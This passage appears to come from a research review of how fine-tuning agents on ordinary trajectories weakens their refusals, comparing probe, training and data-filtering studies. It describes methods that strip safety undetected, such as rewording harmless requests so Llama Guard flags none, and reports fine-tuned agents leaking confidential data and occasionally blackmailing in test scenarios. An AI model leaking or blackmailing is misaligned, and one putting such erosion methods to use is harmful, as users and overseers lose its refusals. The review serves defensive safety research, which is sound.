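The second row probably comes from a different test run. Its score of 84.3% on the household coding tasks fits 113 successes in all 134 tasks, whereas the main comparison's 71.8% fits 89 successes in the 124 tasks left after the researchers set ten aside for tuning. Adding those ten back could have raised the count to 99 at most, so something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the training run. Random sampling is an unlikely cause because the temperature was 0 throughout.

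The AAAI version doesn't resolve the discrepancy. In it, Hahm and colleagues keep the result of the prefix experiment and change the main web results, without giving a reason for either. The new percentages fit 73 harmful tasks instead of 63:

| Web agent, AAAI version | Refused, before and after | Completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 → 5 | 24 → 47 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 3 → 3 | 15 → 40 |
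| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 8 | 36 → 44 |

Ten extra tasks cannot account for these changes. Qwen2.5's parent completed 9 tasks in the preprint and 36 in the AAAI version, and GLM-4's parent completed fewer tasks when the total was larger. The researchers must have rerun at least some of the tests under different conditions or replaced some of the tasks.

Qwen2.5's harmful completion rate rises by 43 points in the preprint, the largest increase of any agent, but by only 11 points in the revised AAAI version. The margin of error on the smaller rise is about 16 points if the two runs are treated as independent, so it could be chance. The jump from 9 to 36 harmful tasks is therefore not a firm result. GLM-4's increase grew from 27 points in the preprint to 34 in the AAAI version and still comes entirely from $C$.

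The revision weakens Llama's result less. Fine-tuning raises its harmful completion rate by 32 points in the revised table, although that version's introduction still gives the old figure of 38. Lost refusals account for 9 to 13 of the 32 points. In every version, the fine-tuned agent refuses at most 8% of harmful tasks, compared with 26% to 32% for the original model. The coding figures are identical in both versions.

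### Caution that survived further training

The main contrary evidence comes from Plaut, who expected helpfulness training to undo earlier safety training, as it had in chat models, but found that 84% of the safety gains survived. Hahm and colleagues also used two of the four models Plaut tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the choice of model cannot explain the disagreement.

Plaut ran 27 language models on the 144 ToolEmu tasks, producing 3,888 trajectories. Two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, also acted as judges and scored each trajectory from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. For each task, Plaut paired trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points and used DPO to train the models to prefer the higher-scoring one. The first stage of training used the safety scores, and the second used the helpfulness scores. Half of the tasks were used for training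 and half for testing, and each trained model was tested with the judge whose scores had not been used in its training.

The first stage, safety training, changed the model's behaviour a great deal. When asked to raise a patient's dose of metformin, the original Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote the existing order. After the training, it asked the user for the dose.

To measure how much of this survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model. With $S$ as the average safety score,

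$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the earlier gains, and 1 means that it removed none of them. In a made-up example with scores of 2.4, 1.4 (helpfulness only) and 2.6 (safety only), in the order of the formula's labels, persistence is $1.0/1.2$, or 0.83. Plaut repeated the experiment at two values of $\beta$, the DPO setting that controls how far a model may drift from its starting point. A lower $\beta$ allows more drift. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

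| Model | Persistence at $\beta=0.05$ | Persistence at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 (0.83–1.04) | 0.89 (0.78–1.00) |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 (0.68–0.91) | 0.64 (0.50–0.78) |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 (0.68–0.83) | 0.78 (0.68–0.90) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 (0.74–1.03) | 1.05 (0.81–1.38) |
| Average | 0.84 (0.79–0.90) | 0.84 (0.76–0.94) |

Llama kept about nine tenths of its trained caution in one study and a quarter of its web refusals in the other. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the difference.

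Most ToolEmu requests are legitimate, so the safe response is usually to check something or ask a question instead of refusing, and this is also fairly helpful. Plaut's scoring typically gives 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness to an agent that points out what is missing and offers options, while a total refusal gets 0 for helpfulness. Training for helpfulness should therefore be much less likely to remove a clarifying question than a refusal. Plaut similarly suggests that safety training may already leave a model close to a good solution for helpfulness.

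The way Plaut selected training pairs may also have helped preserve the model's caution. An agent that completes the task directly but unsafely typically scores 3 for helpfulness, one point more than an agent that asks first. Scores within a pair had to differ by at least two points, so the second stage would rarely have paired these two behaviors and may have contained few examples that taught the model to stop asking. Plaut doesn't discuss this possibility, which would be easy to test by allowing one-point differences.

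The kind of task on which models learned to be safe may matter too. Plaut trained models to be cautious on ToolEmu tasks, which had the same format as the later training and the test. Hahm and colleagues relied on the safety training done by the models' makers, and those models refused few harmful tasks in agent format even before fine-tuning. Safety learned on agent tasks might be more durable on those tasks than safety carried over from chat, but neither study tests this directly.

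The training methods also differ, since Plaut used DPO and Hahm and colleagues used SFT. Unlike SFT, DPO penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, which in Plaut's second stage was the safety-trained model. Plaut points out that the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models far more, so the penalty alone can't explain the result.

A more mundane explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. The original models already scored between 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had little room to improve. When Plaut reversed the order and trained for safety second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains survived on average. A strong enough second stage could therefore undo most of the first stage's gains. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

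Models trained for safety and then helpfulness stayed safer than those trained only for helpfulness, but they were also less helpful. Across all of Plaut's training methods, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness, and in a linear fit, changes in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in helpfulness changes. Some models in the training data, such as GPT-5.1, scored well on both, but none of the four trained models did.

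### When to expect a loss

Training on harmless data does not always weaken refusal. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. Some versions complied with most harmful requests, while in others compliance rose by less than 10 percentage points or not at all. A developer who finds no loss of refusal may therefore have tested correctly.

The requests in the training examples seem to affect how much safety is lost. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on harmless answers to prompts it would originally have refused made it much more harmful, while training it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples barely changed it. Like the Alpaca prompts, routine agent tasks are requests that an aligned model would accept, yet the Llama web agent lost three quarters of its refusals after training on ordinary web tasks. The chat result is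 therefore a poor basis for assuming that routine trajectories do no damage, at least until someone repeats the experiment with agents.

It is also unclear how model size affects the loss of refusal. All five models in the study by Hahm and colleagues came out in 2024, and the three open ones have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training on harmless trajectories raised the rate at which a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, leaked information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. That test measured what the agent did on its own initiative, not whether it refused harmful requests.

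The parent model's refusal rate in the agent's own format is the best guide to how much refusal fine-tuning will remove. If the parent refuses a fair share of harmful tasks and the training data consist of trajectories to imitate that contain no refusals, a team should plan for losing most of those refusals and treat a result like GPT-4o-mini's as good luck. If the parent refuses almost nothing, the refusal rate will hardly change, and the extra danger will come from the agent's new competence. Plaut's result gives some reason to hope that caution taught on agent tasks would last longer, but it comes from a different training method. Running SFT on Plaut's safety-trained models with ordinary trajectories would show whether the models stay cautious.

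## Why the model refuses less while still recognising harm

A lower refusal rate could mean that a model no longer recognises harmful requests, or that it recognises them and carries them out anyway. Measurements on chat models strongly suggest that they mostly still recognise harmful requests but are less likely to refuse them. The evidence from agents is more limited but suggests the same.

Fine-tuning may reduce refusals by overwriting what the model had learned about harm, so that it processes a request to buy cocaine much like a request to buy bananas. A second explanation is that the model still distinguishes the two requests, but the distinction has less effect on what it does. A third is that the first few tokens of the response shift from refusing to acting, and the rest of the response follows from them. The second and third explanations are compatible with each other, because recognition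 of harm would have to influence the first token to produce a refusal, but forgetting is an alternative to both.

### The opening of the response

Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so a response that begins "I cannot" usually goes on to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training mostly shapes these first few tokens. If so, further training can easily remove refusals, because it only has to change how responses begin.

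Agent trajectories train the opening directly. In the format of the kettle task, every recorded response starts with a command or a note about the page, and training makes those openings more likely. Suppose, to simplify, that a response can open only with a refusal or an action, and that the model gives these openings the scores $z_R$ and $z_A$. The probability of a refusal is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_R-z_A)}}$$

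In a made-up example, the parent model scores refusing 2 points higher than acting when a request is harmful and 6 points lower when it is harmless, so it refuses the harmful request 88% of the time and the harmless one 0.2% of the time. If training raises the score for acting by 4 points on every request, refusing scores 2 points lower than acting for the harmful request and 10 points lower for the harmless one. The model now refuses the harmful request only 12% of the time, but the gap between the two requests is still 8 points. It could therefore lose most of its refusals and still tell the requests apart as well as before.

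Hahm and colleagues looked for this shift in their Llama agents. Before training, all of the model's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on the coding tasks began with "I can't". The web figure is partly a result of WebDojo's phrase matching. After training on web trajectories, the model gave high probability to tokens that begin an action, even on harmful tasks.

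When the fine-tuned agents were forced to begin with "I can't", the web agent's refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, so the opening words can determine whether it refuses. But its success on harmless web tasks also fell by more than half. The coding agent's refusal rate rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, and it still completed 48% of the harmful tasks, possibly because it can write a sentence and then run code in the same response. The first-token explanation therefore fits the web agent well but the coding agent only in part. It also does not show whether the model still recognises the harm when it starts to act.

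### Signs of recognition in fine-tuned agents

Hahm and colleagues trained linear probes on their web agents' activations for 920 harmful and 920 harmless chat requests, averaging the activations over all the tokens in each input. A positive score means the probe classifies the input as harmful. The table shows the average scores on the 70 harmful WebDojo tasks.

| Web agent | Average over the input | Final token | Final token with a safety prefix |
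|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.14 | −4.87 | 2.29 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 3.93 | −6.88 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.45 | −8.18 | 3.91 |

The input as a whole scored as harmful in all three agents, and phrases such as "hacking tools" scored especially high. But the final token, from which the model computes the start of its response, scored as harmless. When the researchers put a safety prefix at the start of the response, the final token's score became positive (harmful) and the agents refused more. Similar text at the end of the user's prompt worked much less well for Llama. Its final score stayed negative, at −1.67, and it refused 14% of the harmful tasks, compared with 79% with the prefix.

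This pattern is consistent with a weakened link, but it isn't strong evidence that fine-tuning weakened the link. The researchers fitted a new probe to each agent, so a positive score doesn't show that the parent model's representation of harm survived. They show how the scores changed with training only in a figure of example tasks, where the final token's score falls on the harmful task. They also trained the probes on averages over whole chat requests, so scores for single tokens of a web prompt may not be comparable. Harmless tasks might also produce a negative score at the final token, but the table doesn't include them.

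### One frozen probe for each parent

In a November 2026 study of chat models, Cao and colleagues avoided several of these problems by fitting probes on each parent model and applying them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. This shows whether the parent's own distinction between harmful and harmless requests remains after fine-tuning. A probe refitted after training could succeed even if that information were now represented elsewhere in the model.

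The researchers made the 138 fine-tuned versions by training eight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They used LoRA for 120 and made the other 18 by fully fine-tuning two of the models on three datasets. They fitted the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and kept another 288 of each for testing.

The probes read the activations at two points in the input. One is the last token of the request, where the model has just processed everything the user asked for. The other is the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer there. For each point, the researchers measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were, relative to their spread, and compared the result with the parent's:

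$$d'=\frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}}-\bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{parent}}}$$

Here $\bar s$ is an average score and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation. A retention of 1 means the frozen probe separates the two kinds of request as well as it did in the parent.

The choice of dataset strongly affected refusals. On the seven main models, training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs. Dolly did so in 18 runs, and Code-Alpaca, a set of coding instructions, in 15. Training on mathematics word problems from GSM8K or medical exam questions from MedQA usually left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K. Counting a rise of at least 10 points as weakened refusals, 84 of the 138 versions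 had them. The table gives the median retention for versions with and without weakened refusals.

| Probe and where it reads | Refusals weakened | Refusals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen harm probe, end of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Frozen harm probe, end of template | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted harm probe, end of template | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe for request length, end of template | 0.58 | 0.72 |

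At the end of the request, the frozen probe still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was at least 0.9987 in every version, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. If the models had forgotten which requests were harmful, the AUROC should have fallen.

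At the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had stayed in place. At the parent model's threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. The distinction had shrunk but was still there, since the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation it kept (a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 versions).

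The same relationship holds for individual requests. On a scale where the parent's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models still refused had a median score of 0.62 at the end of the template, compared with 0.39 for those they complied with. At the end of the request, the ones they complied with still scored 0.95. For example, after Alpaca training, a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the end of the template, and Llama complied. A request about stealing personal information stayed close to 1, and Llama refused it. Most of the harmful requests that fine-tuned models complied with were not borderline cases for the parent, and the parent's scores were poor predictors of which requests these would be.

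These movements don't match the made-up example above. If training had raised the preference for acting by the same amount on every request, the harmless requests would have moved too. A general preference for acting could still exist in activations the probe doesn't read, but something specific to harmful requests also changed.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, because the control probe in the last row of the table also became worse at telling long requests from short ones at the end of the template. Length has nothing to do with harm, so training evidently disturbs this position in general. But the harm signal fell much further where refusals weakened, and it followed the loss of refusals more closely than the length signal did.

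The near-perfect scores at the end of the request are also partly due to the test data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could tell them apart by style as well as by harmfulness. Matching the requests for length changed little, but the parents' probes did worse on collections they had not been fitted to. On those collections, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and 46% at the end of the template. Recognition of harm may therefore weaken somewhat too, though far less than its connection to refusal.

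Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, so the change at the end of the template could cause the drop in refusals or merely accompany it.

### From chat models to agents

The training data in this study were chat instructions and exam-style questions, so applying the result to agents is an inference. The inference is reasonable because SFT on trajectories also trains the first token of each response, and Hahm and colleagues found a similar contrast between the input and its final token. But nobody has yet applied a frozen probe from the parent model to agents fine-tuned on trajectories.

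The link between recognising harm and refusing may be weaker in agents even before fine-tuning. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, 2026) used a set of 2,304 prompts to test five models on the same requests with and without tools. When given tools, the models did not refuse 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. Activations along a direction associated with refusal also fell in four of the five models when tools were available. Strengthening that direction nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at levels that also suppressed harmless calls or spoiled the output. The refusal direction therefore explains only part of the gap between chat and tool use.

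*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* similarly finds that models with tools keep substantial information about harmfulness but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it. Fine-tuning an agent may therefore further weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing, which the tools have already weakened. That would help explain why the Llama web agent lost so many refusals after fine-tuning on trajectories that look nothing like harmful requests.

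In agent tasks, more text also separates the request from the response. In a chat prompt, only a few template tokens lie between the two points that Cao and colleagues measured. In the web agents' prompts, the request comes before the history of actions and the contents of the current page. If the harm signal has to persist through all that text, a repair that works in chat could fail on a long task. Takehi and colleagues found that models refused more often when the request was repeated just before the final answer, which fits this idea.

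The evidence is also limited for models that reason before they answer. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After instruction-style training, the harm signal again stayed intact at the end of the request but weakened at the end of the template. However, the training almost stopped the model from reasoning, so its answers before and after were not comparable. An agent trained to keep reasoning might recover the distinction between harmful and harmless requests as it reasons, or it might find reasons to comply anyway. The study also didn't cover reinforcement learning, which could change a search agent's behaviour along a different direction in its activations.

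### Where the link weakens

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe refusal as routing. In their account, a model learns to represent harmful content during its original training on text, and safety training later connects those representations to refusals. Fine-tuning disturbs the connection but leaves the representations mostly in place.

After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's share of unsafe responses to harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training was aggressive, with five passes over the data at five times the learning rate that Hahm and colleagues used. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

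To follow refusal through the network, the researchers used a version of Llama that they had first trained on 10,000 extra safety examples. They decoded its activations after each layer as if they were the final output. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Fine-tuning had left the refusal signal in place but made the compliance signal stronger than it, much as in the made-up example.

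They also copied activations from the version before fine-tuning into the version after it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the output of the last layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. After that layer, the model only normalises the output and converts it into word scores, so copying it is almost the same as copying the answer. Copying earlier layers had a weaker effect, but this result is more informative because it suggests that later layers in the fine-tuned model push the response back towards compliance.

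Cao and colleagues place the start of the change earlier. Between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, the harm signal in versions of their models that lost refusals diverged from the signal in versions that kept them. The change was visible by the halfway point in five of the eight models. Both studies found a change just before the answer begins, but they differ on how deep in the network it starts. Their methods may explain some of the difference, because one tracks scores for particular words and the other tracks a general harm signal. *HARC* (2026), which studied models without further fine-tuning, found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, so a model could represent harm there without refusing.

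Guo and colleagues also tested how easily refusals return. Ten safety examples cut unsafe responses to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 examples, and 50 did the same for a model fine-tuned on 5,000. Ten examples can hardly teach a model what counts as harmful across many subjects, so the model presumably still had that knowledge. It could instead have learned to refuse almost anything that looks risky. The researchers tested it on knowledge, reading and science questions, which would not reveal over-refusal.

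Forgetting may still matter when training is long or aggressive. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama's MMLU score fell to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and Guo and colleagues suspect that the model had really forgotten knowledge at that scale. If an agent refuses less and has also become much worse at general tasks, its ability to recognise harm may be damaged too.

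### Why so little training is enough

Refusals are fragile, perhaps partly because they are formulaic. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". When they trained models to give a fixed response, the models learned a refusal as easily as a sentence unrelated to the request, both within about 100 steps. A refusal learned this way has little connection to the content of the request, so later training might overwrite it without changing much else.

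To test this, the researchers trained three base models on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests. The responses to the harmful requests were either fixed refusals or explanations of why that particular request was harmful. They then trained the models on another 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful responses before and after this last stage.

| Base model | Trained on fixed refusals | Trained on specific explanations |
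|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

All three models were safer after fine-tuning with specific explanations than without them. But the explanations clearly reduced the loss of safety only in Llama, where harmful responses rose by 26 points instead of 38. The increase was similar with and without them in Mistral, and slightly larger with them in Qwen2.5. Much of the benefit therefore came from a safer starting point. These results modestly support the idea that formulaic wording makes refusals easy to lose.

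Another line of work explains the fragility through the geometry of the weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from an approximation for the loss of safety after a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights:

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly changing the weights in each direction affects the probabilities of safe responses. A few directions have a large effect, and most have almost none. In a model with billions of weights, training on an unrelated task should almost never move the weights along the sensitive directions, so it is puzzling that it often does.

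Their answer is that training follows a curved path. After training for a time $t$, the change in the weights is approximately

$$\Delta\theta(t)\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $\nabla g$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the second term can have one. Movement in those directions then grows with $t^2$. Since the damage depends on the square of that movement, it grows with $t^4$, and doubling the training time would cause 16 times the damage. Safety could seem stable at first and then fail quickly.

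The mathematics describes early training under certain conditions, one of which is that the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues could not measure this bending directly because it required too much computation, but they confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They also found that the overlap between an update and those directions mostly distinguished harmful datasets from safer ones in full fine-tuning, but didn't reliably predict the damage for LoRA, which many developers use.

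The timing in the study by Cao and colleagues fits the theory poorly. In LoRA runs that weakened refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 of the 200 steps, and by 22 points at the end. If compliance had grown with the fourth power of the number of steps throughout the run, well under 1% of the final rise would have occurred by step 25. This doesn't refute the theory, because the formula describes a quantity other than compliance, but any fourth-power phase was probably over within the first few steps.

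The two geometric accounts also differ on the model before fine-tuning. Both hold that safety depends on few directions. Springer and colleagues assume these directions are sharply curved, so small changes along them do large damage. Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes them about 100 times flatter in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 examples then makes the last layer 11.2 times sharper for refusals, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

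That sharpening could be a result of lost refusals as well as a cause. Guo and colleagues calculate curvature from the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, which shrinks as the refusal becomes more certain. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is $1-p$, which is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. A model will therefore look sharper by this measure when it becomes less certain about refusing. Neither account yet reliably predicts which agent trajectories will do damage.

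### What each explanation means for repair

The evidence suggests that fine-tuned models usually still recognise harm, so developers don't usually have to teach them again with examples of every kind of harm they care about. It also suggests that developers can usually rely on a monitor that reads the model's activations, which wouldn't work if the model had forgotten what counts as harmful. A probe fitted to the parent model's activations at the end of the request should keep working after ordinary fine-tuning, although a developer would need to check it on agent prompts and unfamiliar kinds of request.

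If the link between recognising harm and refusing has weakened, a repair should restore that link. Training on a small number of safety trajectories might be enough, as might changing the model's activations while the agent runs. It is hard to make the model refuse harmful tasks without also refusing harmless ones. Steering with the probes from Hahm and colleagues made the Llama web agent refuse 96% of harmful tasks, but also 98% of harmless ones. Cao and colleagues do not establish whether the signal that remains at the end of the request can be used to restore refusals.

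If the first-token explanation is right, simpler measures could help, such as placing a safety prefix at the start of the response or protecting the first few tokens during training. An agent begins a new response at every step, so these measures have to work each time. Controlling the opening is not always enough, since the coding agent wrote "I can't" and still carried on.

The geometric theory implies that choosing safe directions once, before training, won't protect refusals if the training path later bends towards sensitive ones. A developer would have to update the constraint during training or check refusals at several checkpoints. Checking with the frozen probe at the end of the template takes little compute, because it needs only one pass through the model per request and no generated answer. In the LoRA runs that lost refusals, the probe had already lost half its separation after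 25 steps, before most of the rise in compliance. Its readings are comparable only among versions of the same parent model. Qwen3-32B kept 57% to 76% of its separation while its refusals weakened, whereas some versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42% to 50% with little loss of refusal.

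## Choosing training trajectories and training settings

Developers choose which trajectories to train an agent on and which training settings to use. Both choices can affect how much safety the agent loses, but researchers have tested few of the options on agents.

| Choice | Evidence from agent trajectories | Evidence from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Which model writes the trajectories | One study, of leaking rather than refusal | Not covered here |
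| Deleting harmful steps | The same study | Not covered here |
| Avoiding harmless requests that the parent would refuse | None known | One study of chat data |
| Removing examples by their predicted effect on the model | None known | Several studies, mostly of instruction data |
| LoRA or full fine-tuning | No direct comparison | Chat data |
| Learning rate and number of steps | No direct comparison | Chat data and multiple-choice questions |
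| Penalty for drifting from the parent | Plaut's DPO runs and one commercial model | Several studies |

### Why a search for harmful content is not enough

Finding and deleting the harmful actions in training trajectories made no difference to the loss of safety when May Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on sets of about 1,000 synthetic trajectories (*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, July 2026).

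Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote the first set of trajectories from instructions that required an adversarial step. While doing an ordinary job, such as analysing students' quiz results, the agent had to find and remove an obstacle, for example by killing another program. Gemini then made a second set by copying the first without those steps or any reference to their results. It wrote a third set that was harmless from the start, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fourth from the same tasks and instructions. ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset, was an outside comparison.

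Dixit trained the models with LoRA for three passes over the data. Dixit then tested each model 1,000 times in a scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment suite where the model could leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | 4.6% | 3.5–6.1% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Harmless, written by Claude | 11.0% | 9.0–13.1% |
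| Harmless, written by Gemini | 15.5% | 13.2–17.8% |
| Adversarial | 24.9% | 22.3–27.7% |
| Adversarial, with the harmful steps deleted | 24.6% | 22.0–27.4% |

(Dixit gives the intervals for ToolACE and the two harmless sets. The others come from Wilson's formula for 1,000 runs.)

The filtered set contained no adversarial actions, yet it led to 9 points more leaking than the set that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start. Dixit concludes that the adversarial instructions left traces throughout the trajectories. A language model found no suspicious tool names, so the traces may be in subtler word choices or in the order of the calls. Renaming the tools and arguments at random would help distinguish between these two explanations.

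The filter's instructions complicate this explanation because they also required Gemini to delete checks on permissions and available resources, which a careful agent might make. The filtered set may therefore have taught the model to go ahead without checking, which could have cancelled some of the benefit of deleting the harmful steps.

The study covers one model and one wording of each test scenario, so the intervals show only how much results vary when the same prompt is rerun. Dixit reports one training run for each dataset, and another seed might close the 4.5-point gap between Gemini's and Claude's trajectories. The rise from 4.6% to almost 25% is much harder to attribute to chance. Leaking is also different from a loss of refusals. Other misbehaviour was rare, with blackmail below 3% and no model scheming in a separate set of tests from Apollo Research.

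Scores on four standard safety benchmarks, including tests of toxic language and dangerous knowledge, worsened by broadly similar amounts whatever the training data, so a developer could not have used them to tell which dataset to avoid.

A developer who buys or generates trajectories should find out which model wrote them and what instructions it was given. If those instructions asked for misbehaviour, generating new trajectories from harmless instructions is safer than cleaning the old ones.

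### Harmless requests that the parent would refuse

Training data can also weaken refusals when both the requests and the responses are harmless. In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues reworded harmless Alpaca instructions so that the parent model was more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Training on these pairs taught the model to answer instead of refusing, and the change carried over to harmful requests.

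Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content, flagged none of the examples. After 300 training steps on them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests averaged 2.82 on a five-point harm scale, where 1 is a clear refusal. The average was 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 after training on openly harmful ones.

The effect occurs only if the parent is strongly inclined to refuse the training requests and the model has no shortcut that lets it fit the answers without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. A cue that appears in the same place every time is one such shortcut.

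To test the first condition, Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 examples with the same answers. They measured the parent's inclination with the refusal loss

$$\mathcal L(r\mid x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid x,\ r_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the request and $r$ is a fixed refusal, "I can't fulfill that request", with $T$ tokens. A lower loss means that the parent finds this refusal more likely.

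| Refusal loss | Training requests the parent refused | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

The same examples with their original wording gave a harm score of 1.00. Each row comes from a single training run, but the scores rise steadily with the parent's tendency to refuse.

For the second condition, the researchers added alarming words to harmless requests. When four such words came at the end of every request, the parent model refused 94% of the requests, but after training it answered only 5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. When the same words were scattered through the text, the parent refused 91%, and after training it answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. The model could apparently learn to ignore words that always came at the end, so its refusals of harmful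 requests barely changed.

Nobody has tested this on agents, but some agent data could plausibly meet both conditions. Legitimate tasks in security testing, account deletion, password recovery or the moderation of abusive posts can sound dangerous, and their wording varies. Ordinary web tasks, such as shopping for a kettle, don't sound dangerous, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain why Hahm and colleagues saw refusals disappear after training on such tasks.

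The way developers collect trajectories could add to the problem. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, made its training data. A model tried each task up to six times, and a judge scored both refusals and wrong answers as zero. If the model refused a task twice and then completed it, only the completion could enter the training set. This rule is sensible for quality, but it selects compliant responses to any request that the model sometimes refuses. A team with a similar pipeline should record the refusals and inspect those tasks before training.

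The second condition may also protect agents less than chat models. An agent might learn a narrow rule never to refuse when its instructions list tools. Harmful requests to the agent arrive in the same format, so the rule would apply to them too. In the chat experiments, the harmful test requests didn't contain the added words, so ignoring those words did little damage.

A developer can check for such data by running the parent on every training request in the agent's own format, counting refusals and calculating the refusal loss. Calculating the loss takes one pass through the model per request, without generating any text. If the developer deleted every high-risk task, the agent would get no practice at them and might refuse similar tasks later.

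It is unclear how many such tasks are too many. When the reworded share of 1,000 chat examples rose from 10% to 100%, the share of harmful requests answered without a refusal phrase rose from 11% to 94%, with most of the increase coming after the reworded share passed 70%. But when up to 2,000 summarisation or maths examples were added to 1,000 reworded ones, the share of harmful requests answered this way stayed at 79% or higher in all but one mixture. The number of reworded examples may matter more than their share, so adding many routine trajectories might not make such tasks safe.

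### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Another approach is to estimate how each example would change the model and remove the most damaging ones. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, did this with gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example pushes the weights. They scored each example $z$ as

$$s(z)=\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),\,g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

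where $g(z)$ is the gradient for the example, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient for harmful answers to a few harmful requests, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average for safe answers to the same requests. A high score means that the example pushes the model towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones. They used only the first ten tokens of each response, where a model usually starts either to refuse or to help.

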